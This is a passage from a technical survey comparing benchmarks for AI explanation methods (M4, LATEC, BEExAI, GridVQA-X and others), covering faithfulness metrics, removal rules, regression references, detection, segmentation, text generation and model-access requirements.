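An average over all the test cases can hide a failure on one class. If the score is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and the classes are equally common, the average is 0.5. Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, which for two classes is half the difference between the class averages. The adjusted score here is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. They also report that the replacement rules with the strongest overall effect often had the largest differences between classes. Choosing the rule with the strongest overall effect can therefore make this problem worse.

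In text, deleting a token shifts the position of everything after it and can change how the tokenizer splits the remaining text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by keeping the text intact and blocking the model's attention to the chosen tokens. The metrics of Zhao and Shan (2024), described in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), randomly mask the vectors that represent the tokens, with probabilities that depend on the importance scores, so a token can be partly removed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) argues that results depend on the removal rule and that comparisons should use the same one throughout.

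Explanation faithfulness on text can vary widely by language and model, even under the same removal rule. *ICE* (2026) compared language models across several languages and found faithfulness scores from 12.0% to 82.7%. When the test deleted tokens, Llama 3.1 scored highest on French, at 80.8%, while GPT-2 scored 15.8%, which the paper classes as anti-faithful. Tokenization was only part of the reason. GPT-2 splits Hindi into far more tokens than French, yet a gradient-based explainer reached 66% on Hindi. *ICE* therefore presents its results as interactions between model, language, dataset and removal rule, and doesn't rank languages. A benchmark that lists text as a supported data type but tests only English film reviews has narrower coverage than that label suggests.

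### M4: the same metrics on images and text

In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) set out to score explainers with the same metrics across data types. For images, they used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and nine classifiers. For text, they used film reviews and five language models that classify each review as positive or negative.

M4 has five faithfulness metrics:

- MoRF ("most relevant first") is the average drop in the model's output as the most important parts disappear one after another.
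- ABPC is the degradation score under another name.
- Infidelity compares the importance scores with the effect of random changes to the input. Lower is better.
- PScore measures how closely an explanation for one model matches the average explanation across several models.
- SynScore uses models trained on images with painted patches that reverse the correct label. A good explanation should point to the patch.

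The ResNet-50 results show why it helps to subtract the score for one removal order from the score for the other. Removing pixels at random gave a MoRF of 0.599. Removing those chosen by GradCAM, which builds a heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, was hardly better at 0.628. Much of the drop apparently came from damage to the image, regardless of which pixels were removed. On ABPC, which uses the difference between the two orders, the random explanation scored 0.008 and GradCAM 0.424. Integrated Gradients scored best on MoRF, SmoothGrad on infidelity, and GradCAM on the other three metrics.

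Across all pairs of models and explainers, ABPC and PScore had the highest positive correlation of any two metrics, at 0.58. Infidelity agreed with PScore about as well (−0.59, negative because lower infidelity is better). MoRF and ABPC correlated at only 0.29, although both remove the most important parts first. MoRF had almost no correlation with PScore or infidelity, even though all five metrics are meant to measure faithfulness.

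Agreement between models was no better. Li and colleagues standardised each metric within each model and added up the results. On this combined score, GradCAM did best for ResNet-50, but Integrated Gradients did best for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which are deeper versions of the same network. Changing the data type had a clearer effect on SmoothGrad, which came last for all five language models but for none of the four vision transformers. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is the noise that SmoothGrad has to add to the vectors representing tokens, because the right amount is hard to find.

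The metrics are not exactly the same across data types. The paper has no text counterpart to SynScore's painted patches. The published comparison of how strongly each language model's scores vary between explainers covers only MoRF, ABPC and PScore, and it omits PScore for RoBERTa. RoBERTa splits text into tokens differently from the other models, so its explanations don't line up with theirs. Li and colleagues left LIME out of the combined image scores because its implementation groups pixels into regions, which they thought made the comparison unfair. Because they standardised scores within each model, the combined score can show that SmoothGrad does worse than other explainers on text, but not that it is less faithful on text than on images.

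### LATEC: images, volumes and point clouds

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) presents a larger benchmark called LATEC. It covers 2D images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points in space. Each data type has three datasets and three model architectures, of which two are convolutional or similar networks and one is a transformer. LATEC tests 17 explainers with 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness (whether explanations stay stable under small changes) and three for complexity.

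The total of 7,560 combinations is lower than the product of all the counts because some explainers don't fit some models. Three explainers use attention weights, so they work only on transformers. Three others, GradCAM and its relatives, are absent from the point-cloud results. Images have 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 pairs of explainer and architecture, which gives 45 × 3 datasets × 20 metrics = 2,700 combinations. Volumes add another 2,700 and point clouds 2,160. All of these combinations test feature importance.

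**Combining metrics that disagree.** Klein and colleagues first checked how much the metrics agreed on the rank of each explainer. For four of the explainers on images, the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks in only about 27 percent of cases. Averaging the raw scores would not help, because the metrics have different scales and a few extreme values can dominate. Their procedure works like this:

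1. For each explainer, metric, dataset and model, take the median of the standardised scores over the test inputs.
2. Average these medians over all the datasets and models of one data type.
3. Rank the explainers separately on each metric.
4. Report the mean and median of each explainer's ranks, together with their standard deviation.

The standard deviation of the ranks shows how much the metrics disagree, which the mean rank can hide. If three metrics rank one explainer 1st, 2nd and 9th, and another 4th every time, both have a mean rank of 4, but their standard deviations are 3.6 and 0.

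A drawback of using ranks is that they discard the size of the differences, so an explainer that narrowly beats the next one gains as much as one that wins easily. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish whether any explainer is faithful in absolute terms.

The table shows how the median faithfulness rank of four explainers changed with the data type. KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a simple model to the explained model's outputs for many altered inputs. LRP Attention works only on transformers. It combines attention weights with a backward pass that distributes the model's output over the input.

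| Explainer | Images (of 17) | Volumes (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Input × gradient | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| LRP Attention | 6 | 3 | 13 |

LIME ranked almost last on images but had the best mean rank of all 14 explainers, 5.2, on point clouds. LRP Attention ranked higher on images than on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute the poor results of LIME and KernelSHAP on images and volumes partly to the high number of dimensions and partly to the difficulty of choosing good regions into which to divide the input. If they are right, some of LIME's weakness on images comes from how the regions are chosen rather than from its basic idea.

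The volume column is less reliable than the other two. Three of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 explainers identically on volumes, and most of those ranks follow the order in which the paper lists the explainers, possibly because of ties or a calculation error. Without those three metrics, LIME's median on volumes would be 12.5 instead of 9, and LRP Attention's would be 7.5 instead of 3. The contrast between images and point clouds doesn't depend on these metrics.

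Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs. They describe it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. That description seems too strong for 3D data, where its median faithfulness rank was 7 of 17 on volumes and 9 of 14 on point clouds.

Within one data type, LATEC's rankings mostly carried over from one dataset or architecture to another. But Gevaert et al. (2024) report in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that results on one image dataset do not necessarily generalise to others. The two findings are partly compatible, because LATEC's ranks come from medians and averages, which smooth out a lot of variation. A user with a single dataset should probably give more weight to Gevaert et al.'s finding.

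The complexity metrics can also mislead on images because they treat every pixel as a separate item. A heatmap that marks one compact region therefore scores as more complex than one that marks a few scattered dots. The metrics' inventors demonstrated them on very small images. On larger ones, Klein and colleagues found that the metrics gave GradCAM's maps high complexity scores even though the maps looked tidy, and they advise caution with these scores.

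LATEC leaves out language. Klein and colleagues explain that language has its own explainers and metrics, which makes a large-scale comparison with the visual data types infeasible. M4 shows that a smaller comparison is possible if the benchmark uses only explainers and metrics that exist for both language and visual data, although even M4 had to drop some metrics.

### A known answer for three data types

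A benchmark can avoid unrealistic inputs if it controls how its data are generated. The synthetic framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues builds on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-drawn birds with separable parts such as a beak, wings and feet. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a test image with a wing removed and the background filled in resembles images the model was trained on. The resulting change in the model's output serves as the reference importance of the wing.

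The image version reduces the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. This makes some species identical, so the number of classes falls from 50 to 47.

The time-series version traces the outline of each bird silhouette and records the distance from each point to the bird's centre, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 values. To remove a wing, the framework erases it from the picture and retraces the outline, keeping the same centre. This avoids having to choose replacement values for the missing part of the sequence.

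The tabular version has three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The model learns to predict whether a sum of sine curves, weighted by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, exceeds 0.6. "Removing" a column means lowering its value by one step, so the altered row is always valid.

The main metric, similarity, adds up the smaller of the two importance values for each part:

$$\text{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

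where $e$ is the explanation and $g$ the reference. With both scaled to sum to 1, a perfect match scores 1. The table shows the average similarity. A dash means that the explainer was not part of that experiment.

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
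| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

No explainer did well everywhere. On silhouettes they were all mediocre, and the differences between them were small compared with the variation between images. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the best results on the other two metrics, which measure how well an explanation separates relevant from irrelevant pixels and how far the two distributions diverge. Its regions follow the bird's outline, so it rarely marks the background, but it doesn't distribute importance correctly among the bird's parts.

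RISE, which hides random stretches of the sequence and records the output, did best on time series. KernelSHAP failed almost completely. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treats every time point as independent, and that the small set of reference sequences may also have hurt it. T-SHAP, a related method that groups time points into windows, reached 0.424, which supports the first explanation. But treating time points separately can't be the whole reason, because LIME reached 0.442 without windows, using its default settings for tables.

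The near-perfect score for the gradient on tables owes a lot to the removal rule. A gradient measures how the output reacts to a tiny change, and lowering a value by 0.01 is a tiny change. The other explainers mostly compare the input with a reference of zero, which is a different question. For example, let the first column be 0.9 and the second 0.2, and look at the sum inside the rule:

| Column | Lowered by one step | Set to zero |
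|---|---|---|
| First (value 0.9, weight 0.5) | 0.0013 | 0.494 |
| Second (value 0.2, weight 0.25) | 0.0037 | 0.077 |

The first column supplies most of the total, but a small step barely changes its contribution because the sine curve is almost flat near 1. An explainer that identifies this column as the main reason differs from the reference here, but it hasn't misdescribed the model.

Comparing the rows also doesn't show that LIME is better on tables than on images, because a high similarity is easy to get with only three columns. If the reference is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an explanation that gives every column a third scores 0.33 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.73, which is higher than LIME's average. The published results don't include such a constant explainer. The models differ in accuracy too, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.98 on tables and 0.63 on time series.

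### Inputs that combine an image and text

Some models take several data types at once. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a diagnostic model that reads a chest X-ray together with a doctor's notes. An image explainer marks an area of the lungs, and a text explainer marks the word "cough". Both explanations look plausible, and together they suggest that the model used both sources, but it may have ignored the X-ray completely.

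The removal formula can detect this if the part removed is the whole X-ray. Suppose the model gives a 0.90 probability of pneumonia, still gives 0.90 with a blank X-ray, and gives 0.20 with blank notes. The X-ray has an importance of 0 and the notes 0.70. However, this doesn't show which parts of the notes matter, and a blank X-ray is hardly a realistic input.

A finer test that removes parts of both an image and a question needs a removal rule for each. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) alters the image's pixels and replaces words in the question with a padding token, which is normally used only to fill empty space. It ranks image parts and words together and removes them in up to 20 groups, so each test needs at most 21 runs of the model. Because the ranking is joint, explainers that rank words higher will tend to look more faithful if padding disrupts the model more than altered pixels do.

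*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder question of how the two inputs work together. It uses generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" In one dataset, some red squares are always in the wrong place, so the model has to use position. In the other, none are, so a model can get the right answer by counting all the red squares. Belsare and colleagues trained the same architecture on each dataset to produce one model that uses position and one that relies on the counting shortcut.

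The shortcut model answered every question correctly on its own kind of data but only 49% of questions on the honest dataset. Of the questions there combining colour, shape and two positional conditions, it answered 8% correctly. It still answered every question without positions correctly, which is good evidence that it had learned the intended shortcut. An adequate explainer should produce clearly different explanations for the two models.

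Three explainers that produce heatmaps mostly failed to distinguish the honest model from the shortcut model. The main metric was the share of total importance that fell on the correct objects. MultiViz scored about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP scored 0.616 for the honest model and 0.689 for the shortcut model, which made the shortcut model appear to reason better. DIME spread importance so widely that its score rose in crowded grids because the correct objects covered more of the picture.

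MultiSHAP located objects well, but it also highlighted red squares on the wrong side of the circle. Belsare and colleagues count this as an error because, they argue, changing any object other than the targets and reference objects cannot affect the answer. But turning a green triangle to the left of the circle into a red square would change the count. A model that does the task as intended must also process a red square on the wrong side in order to exclude it, so assigning some importance to that square may be correct.

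Two other methods, EMAP and InterSHAP, each return a single number for how much the prediction depends on the interaction between image and question. Belsare and colleagues expected this number to rise as questions involved more reference objects, but between one and three reference objects it fell from 0.821 to 0.673 for EMAP and from 0.921 to 0.629 for InterSHAP. EMAP also attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction, which they treat as a hallucination. But counting all the red squares requires both inputs, since the question specifies "red squares" and the image contains the squares. EMAP may well have measured a real interaction, but it cannot distinguish an interaction based on colour and shape from one that also involves position, which is how the two models differ.

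## Tasks: classification, regression and other outputs

The removal formula subtracts one value of $f(x)$ from another, so it only works if the model's output is a single number. Most explainers have the same requirement. The bank's model meets it, but for a model that draws boxes around cars or writes a paragraph, somebody has to choose a number to represent the output, and a fair test must use the same number as the explainer.

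| Task | Output | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | One score per class | The class and the form of its score |
| Regression | A predicted value | A reference value to compare it with |
| Object detection | Boxes, each with a class and a confidence | One box, and whether to explain its class, its position or both |
| Segmentation | A class for every pixel | One region and a way to combine its pixels |
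| Text generation | A sequence of tokens | One token or a whole answer, and which text counts as input |

Even in classification, there is some choice about which output to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the logit, a class's raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities, but a benchmark could instead use the probability or the difference between two classes' scores. If visible fur raises the scores for "husky" and "Shih Tzu" equally, it helps to explain why the model answered "husky" but not why it preferred "husky" to "Shih Tzu". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) criticises existing metrics for neglecting such comparisons.

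A sentiment analysis model that labels reviews as positive or negative is a text classifier and needs no test of its own, although some lists of tasks include sentiment analysis separately. If the model predicts a star rating as a number, the task is regression.

### One house price, three explanations

A classifier has a natural point of comparison, the threshold at which its decision changes. A predicted house price has none. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, therefore want the user to supply a reference value $\tilde{y}$, and they explain the difference

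$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$$

Suppose a model computes prices in euros as 100,000, plus 2,000 per square metre of floor area, minus 5,000 per kilometre from the city centre. (The model and prices are invented.) A house with 120 square metres, 4 km from the centre, comes to 320,000. In a linear model like this one, each feature contributes its weight times its distance from the same feature of a reference house:

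$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

| Reference house | Reference price | Difference to explain | Due to floor area | Due to location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m², 8 km | 260,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 120 m², 8 km | 300,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 110 m², 4 km | 300,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

Floor area matters most when the house is compared with the cheapest one, but not at all when it is compared with an equally large house further out. The last two rows have the same reference price but opposite explanations, so the reference price alone doesn't determine the explanation. Letzgus and colleagues warn that picking one of many possible reference inputs can bias an explanation. Averaging over several reduces the bias but takes more computation.

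They also describe a way to change the reference price while keeping the original reference input. In their example, two bidders at an auction offer 1,100 and 900, and the higher bid sets the price. Compared with no bids, the bidders' Shapley values are 650 and 450. If the seller already values the item at 1,000, only the part of the price above 1,000 needs explaining. The first bidder then gets all 100 and the second gets nothing.

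Explanations of real models also change with the reference used for comparison. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. The explanation highlights the tropics and subtropics when the reference is 0°C, and land and mid-latitude oceans when it is the average for 1850–1880. When the reference is a nearby future year that is 0.3°C warmer, the scores are small everywhere.

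A benchmark can easily get this wrong by using a different reference from the explainer's. Suppose an explainer compares our house with the one in the first row and correctly returns 40,000 for floor area and 20,000 for distance. If the test sets each feature to zero, it gets 240,000 for floor area and −20,000 for distance, because a house 0 km from the centre would cost more. The sign for distance changes with the reference, as it did for the loan applicant's income, so a correct explainer appears wrong.

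Regression also allows a stricter test, because the scores can be in euros and should add up to the difference in price. Letzgus and colleagues note that benchmarks usually check only which features score highest or how they rank. An explainer that returned 4 and 2 instead of 40,000 and 20,000 would pass these benchmarks, but the owner couldn't use its scores as a breakdown of the price.

### Metrics that assume classes

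Some metrics compare explanations for different classes, so adapting them to regression takes more than a new reference value. The random logit test in Quantus, which Le and colleagues list under contrastivity, compares the explanation for one class with the explanation for another. XAIB also has a metric that compares explanations for two labels. Neither comparison is possible for a model that predicts only a price, because it has no second label.

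One possible replacement for the original test is to compare explanations for two reference prices. This works only for explainers with an adjustable reference, and it is hard to say how much the explanation should change. For example, an 80-square-metre reference house 12 km out would give 80,000 for floor area and 40,000 for location, the same proportions as in the first row of the table. If the model predicts several quantities, such as temperature and rainfall, comparing their explanations is closer to the original test.

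The test is already weak with two classes. If the approval score is one minus the rejection score, every field affects both scores by the same amount in opposite directions. A correct heatmap that shows only the size of each effect would therefore be identical for the two classes.

When the explanation is a selected training example, XAIB checks whether that example shares the predicted class. The obvious equivalent for regression is the difference between the model's two predictions. If the selected house has a predicted price of 310,000, it differs from ours by 10,000. Dividing that by the typical difference between two random houses, say 80,000, gives a score of 0.125, where lower is better. The benchmark would still need a threshold for what counts as close enough. Counterfactuals similarly need a target from the user, such as a price above 350,000, because almost any change to the house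 changes its predicted price a little.

Metrics based on a model's accuracy are easier to adapt to regression, since a benchmark can use prediction error instead. But Baer and colleagues' penalty for explanations that work on only one class has no standard regression version. Splitting the houses into price bands might work, although the result would depend on where the bands begin and end.

### BEExAI: three tasks on tables

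*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) presents a benchmark that covers binary classification, multi-class classification and regression, all on tabular data. The paper reports 50 datasets, but its tables add up to 53. Of these, 45 are for regression or binary classification and eight for multi-class classification. Seven of the eight have ten classes and one has three. For regression, the paper leaves out ten datasets on which the models explained less than 30% of the variance.

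The software includes eight feature-importance explainers, six of which appear in the published results. Of its nine metrics, six measure faithfulness, one measures robustness and two measure complexity. Metrics that remove features do so by setting them to zero. Sithakoul and colleagues trained a neural network and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, on each dataset. They drew 1,000 test cases per dataset and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

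The tasks differ in how the benchmark prepares the scores. In classification, it explains the class with the highest predicted probability. Sithakoul and colleagues decided against using the true label because users don't have it in practice. They also tried averaging over all classes, which was slow and gave poor results.

In regression, they ignore the signs of the importance scores and, for four metrics including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the sign of the change in the prediction. They do this because removing an important feature from a classifier's input should lower the probability of the predicted class, while a predicted price may go up or down. With signed scores, features that strongly lower the price would rank last, behind features that hardly matter. On a regression dataset of diamonds, the sufficiency curve indeed moved a lot at the start, little in the middle and a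 lot again at the end.

Ignoring signs fixes the ranking but causes two other problems. First, an explainer that reversed every sign, so that a busy road appeared to raise the price of a house, would get the same benchmark scores. Second, a correct explanation can score worse. One of the metrics, faithfulness correlation, compares the change in price when a group of features is removed with the sum of those features' attributions. If a garden adds 20,000 euros and a busy road takes away 20,000, removing both leaves the price unchanged, but their attributions without signs add up to 40,000.

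The table shows the results for the neural network on the diamonds dataset. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random combinations of features, and saliency is the plain gradient.

| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.884 | 0.110 | 0.068 | 0.194 |
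| Integrated Gradients | 0.838 | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.197 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.784 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.194 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.773 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.205 |
| LIME | 0.728 | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Saliency | 0.302 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.204 |

Saliency's low correlation is unsurprising, because the test sets features to zero instead of changing them slightly. Shapley sampling probably benefits from this test, since it also replaces features and records the change in the output.

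Across all the datasets, Shapley sampling ranked first for neural networks in more than 59% of cases on each of four faithfulness metrics, and no other explainer exceeded 12%. LIME did best on the two complexity metrics, ranking first in 73% and 62% of cases.

Sithakoul and colleagues conclude that these patterns hold for both classification and regression, but their win rates combine all three tasks. Only eight datasets (15%) are multi-class, so an explainer could lose on all of them and still come first in 59% of cases. The article doesn't report scores by task, so it is unclear whether the best explainer depends on the task.

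### Regression with known equations

Higgs and colleagues kept the signs in their own regression benchmark. They trained a neural network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified, chaotic fluid flow. The network uses the system's three current values to predict their values a short time later, almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$).

Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate reference explanations without using the network. They made one for each of three kinds of explanation: the plain derivative, the derivative multiplied by the current value, and the derivative accumulated along a path from a reference state. They compared seven explainers with all three references at 500 points.

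| Agreement with | Matching reference | Reference for another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Sizes (correlation) | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The range for matching sizes leaves out one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that keeps only positive contributions. LRP is the backward pass that LRP Attention also uses. The other results show that a benchmark with a single answer key would give low scores to good explanations of a different kind.

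These references describe the physics, which the network may not match. Saliency returns the network's exact derivative, so any difference from the physical derivative is an error in the network rather than the explainer. The differences were largest in the stable regions, where the network forecast best. Higgs and colleagues take this as a warning that accurate predictions don't prove that a model has learned the right dynamics.

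### Detection and segmentation

An object detector may find five cars in one photograph, but *BSED* (2023) reports that GradCAM, a method developed for classifiers, tends to highlight all objects of the same category instead of the one being explained. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) reports that LIME and RISE can explain a detection's class but not its position.

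*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduced D-RISE, which explains both the location and the class of a detected object. It hides parts of the image, runs the detector again and measures how similar the new detections are to the chosen one. For a detected car, a simplified similarity score could be the overlap between the old and new boxes times the probability of "car". If the original box has a probability of 0.9, its score is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If hiding the wheels reduces the overlap to 0.8 and the probability to 0.5, the score falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The importance of the wheels is the difference between the two scores, 0.5.

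Researchers have tested many explainers on object detectors, but the review *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) gives no definitive ranking because the experiments differ too much. It found that most studies use the photo collections MS-COCO and Pascal VOC. The usual metrics are deletion, insertion and the energy-based pointing game, which measures how much of the heatmap's total importance lies inside the object's box. The pointing game shares the weakness of human annotation, because a correct heatmap loses points if the detector recognises boats partly by the water around them.

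Explainers are also harder to compare when an image contains several objects. *Det-LIME* (2026) compares explainers on images of marine mammals. Its own explainer covers every detected animal, while the others cover only the highest-confidence detection. The study therefore needed a second comparison, restricted to the animals that every method had explained.

For segmentation, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reduces the output to one number by averaging the probability of a class over the target region. The benchmark covers four explainers, three pretrained networks and two photo datasets, Pascal VOC and SBD. It measures deletion, insertion, stability and off-target change, which is how much deletion changes the prediction outside the target. The table compares EGA, which uses gradients, with RIA, which alters regions of the image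 and records the effect.

| Data and explainer | Deletion (higher is better) | Off-target change (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBD, EGA | 0.223 | 0.268 | 0.226 | 0.978 |
| SBD, RIA | 0.453 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.827 |
| VOC, EGA | 0.287 | 0.982 | 0.060 | 0.978 |
| VOC, RIA | 0.522 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.821 |

RIA performs best on deletion, which resembles the way RIA computes its scores, and EGA performs best on insertion and stability. EGA's average off-target change of 0.982 comes almost entirely from DeepLabV3, where it was about 2.57. It was 0.27 and 0.12 for the other two networks, so the average would mislead someone using either of them.

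Results from classification may not hold for segmentation. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) adapted Grad-CAM and related methods to a network that locates crack tips in materials. The heatmaps varied more between methods than in earlier work on classification. Score-CAM did poorly on correctness and completeness, while Grad-CAM++ did well overall.

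### Text generation

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" because an adjective is likely to follow. But an explanation of which part of the English sentence led to "noir" should identify "black".

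There are at least three ways to set up the explanation:

- Explain one token, and give importance scores to both the prompt and the text written so far.
- Explain one token, but keep the earlier output fixed and score only the prompt.
- Explain the whole answer, and score only the prompt.

For a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the log-probabilities:

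$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose the tokens of a two-token answer have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and removing a word from the prompt lowers the second to 0.1. The probability of the answer falls from 0.45 to 0.09, and the word's importance is log(0.45/0.09) = 1.61.

Nguyen measured how much these choices matter, using Integrated Gradients on 120 questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. When all the text could receive importance, the earlier output of the language model, OLMoE, got 29% of it and the question got 25%. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation. When the earlier output was kept fixed, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one.

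Even the form of the score affected the rankings. Nguyen explained the same token using its logit, log-probability and probability, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.47 to 0.62. These figures come from one explainer and short answers, so they may not hold for longer texts, but they are low enough that a benchmark should report which score it used.

Nguyen's rule for a fair test is to change only the text that could receive importance, keep everything else fixed, and recalculate the score of the original answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also keeps the answer fixed in its comparison across six language models, but it uses only seven prompts.

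This requires access to the model's probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) works without them by removing sentences from the input, generating a new answer and measuring its similarity to the old one. This is closer to what a user of a commercial chatbot would see. However, the result depends on the similarity measure, and explainers that match words did well on one measure because of shared wording.

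*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found another source of unfairness, in the metrics of Zhao and Shan that randomly mask tokens according to their importance. An explainer with an average score of 0.8 keeps 80% of the tokens in the sufficiency test, while one with an average of 0.2 keeps only 20%, even if both rank the tokens identically. The proposed correction raises all of an explainer's scores to a power $\alpha$ that brings the average to a fixed target $\pi$:

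$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $m$ is the number of tokens. The study applied the corrected metrics to classification and open-ended generation with Llama and Mistral models. Its own explainer, Grad-ELLM, did well on comprehensiveness, but no explainer dominated on sufficiency.

### Tasks that general benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks for detection, segmentation and text generation are all specialised. XAIB, OpenXAI, M4 and LATEC test only classification. BEExAI also tests regression, but only on tabular data. None of these five covers regression on images or text, such as estimating a person's age from a photograph, although Letzgus and colleagues demonstrate explanations for that task.

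They also cite explainers for clustering and anomaly detection, which the same five benchmarks leave out. In clustering, someone would first have to decide what number to explain, such as how much closer a customer is to one group than to the next.

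## Models: what access an explanation method and its test need

Some explainers only need to run the model, while others need its gradients, its internal calculations or the data it was trained on. The metrics used to test explainers also have access requirements. A bank that rents a language model over the internet can therefore use and test far fewer explainers than one that trained its own.

### Four levels of access

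| Access | Explainers | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | LIME, KernelSHAP | Alter the input many times and record the output |
| Gradients | Saliency, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | Compute how the output reacts to small changes in each part of the input |
| Internal activations | Attention-based explainers, GradCAM, LRP | Read what individual layers compute, or pass the output back through them |
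| Training data | Influence estimates | Estimate how the output would change if the model had learned from different data |

The levels of access overlap. GradCAM uses gradients as well as activations, and the loan explainer that returns similar past applicants needs the bank's records but no gradients. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) needs the model's internals because it carries the correct answer's output vector back through a language model's layers to the input tokens. Influence estimates may need more than the finished model and its training data. For example, the library *dattri-LLM* (2026) captures gradients during training, and its tests include a model with 7 billion parameters.

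The degree of output access also varies. The bank's own model returns a score for every applicant. But Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the interfaces to most widely used language models return, at best, log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. The interfaces to the Claude and GPT-5 families return no log-probabilities.

A few log-probabilities are enough to explain the answer to a yes-or-no question. To turn logits into log-probabilities, a language model subtracts the same constant from all of them, so the constant cancels when we compare two tokens:

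$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) = \text{logit}_{\text{yes}} - \text{logit}_{\text{no}}$$

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.1, so $\ell$ = log(0.8/0.1) = log 8 = 2.08. If deleting one sentence from the prompt changes both probabilities to 0.4, $\ell$ falls to 0, so the sentence has an importance of 2.08. This is the usual removal formula with $\ell$ as the output. Without log-probabilities, a test has to compare the generated texts, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* does.

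### Metrics that need more than the explainer

A metric may need more access than the explainer it scores. OpenXAI's relative representation stability, for example, divides the change in an explanation by the change in the network's first hidden layer. LIME can explain a network without access to that layer, but computing this score for LIME requires it. The metrics in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* mask the vectors that represent tokens, and one version also freezes the model's attention pattern.

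A **model randomisation check** compares explanations of the trained model with explanations of a randomised one, such as a network with scrambled weights. If the explanations stay the same, they can't depend on what the model learned. XAIB uses a check of this kind to measure correctness. Moiseev and colleagues report that random explanations scored 1.78, compared with 0.99 for LIME and 0.88 for SHAP. Random explanations change every time, whether or not the model changes, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation is right.

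**Retraining the model.** Remove-and-retrain deletes the features that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. The new model is trained on data with the same features deleted, so the altered inputs now resemble its training data. But it is a different model from the one being explained. If debts and monthly repayments carry the same information, the new model can stay accurate without debts even if the old one relied on them completely.

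The table shows which explainers and tests work on three kinds of model.

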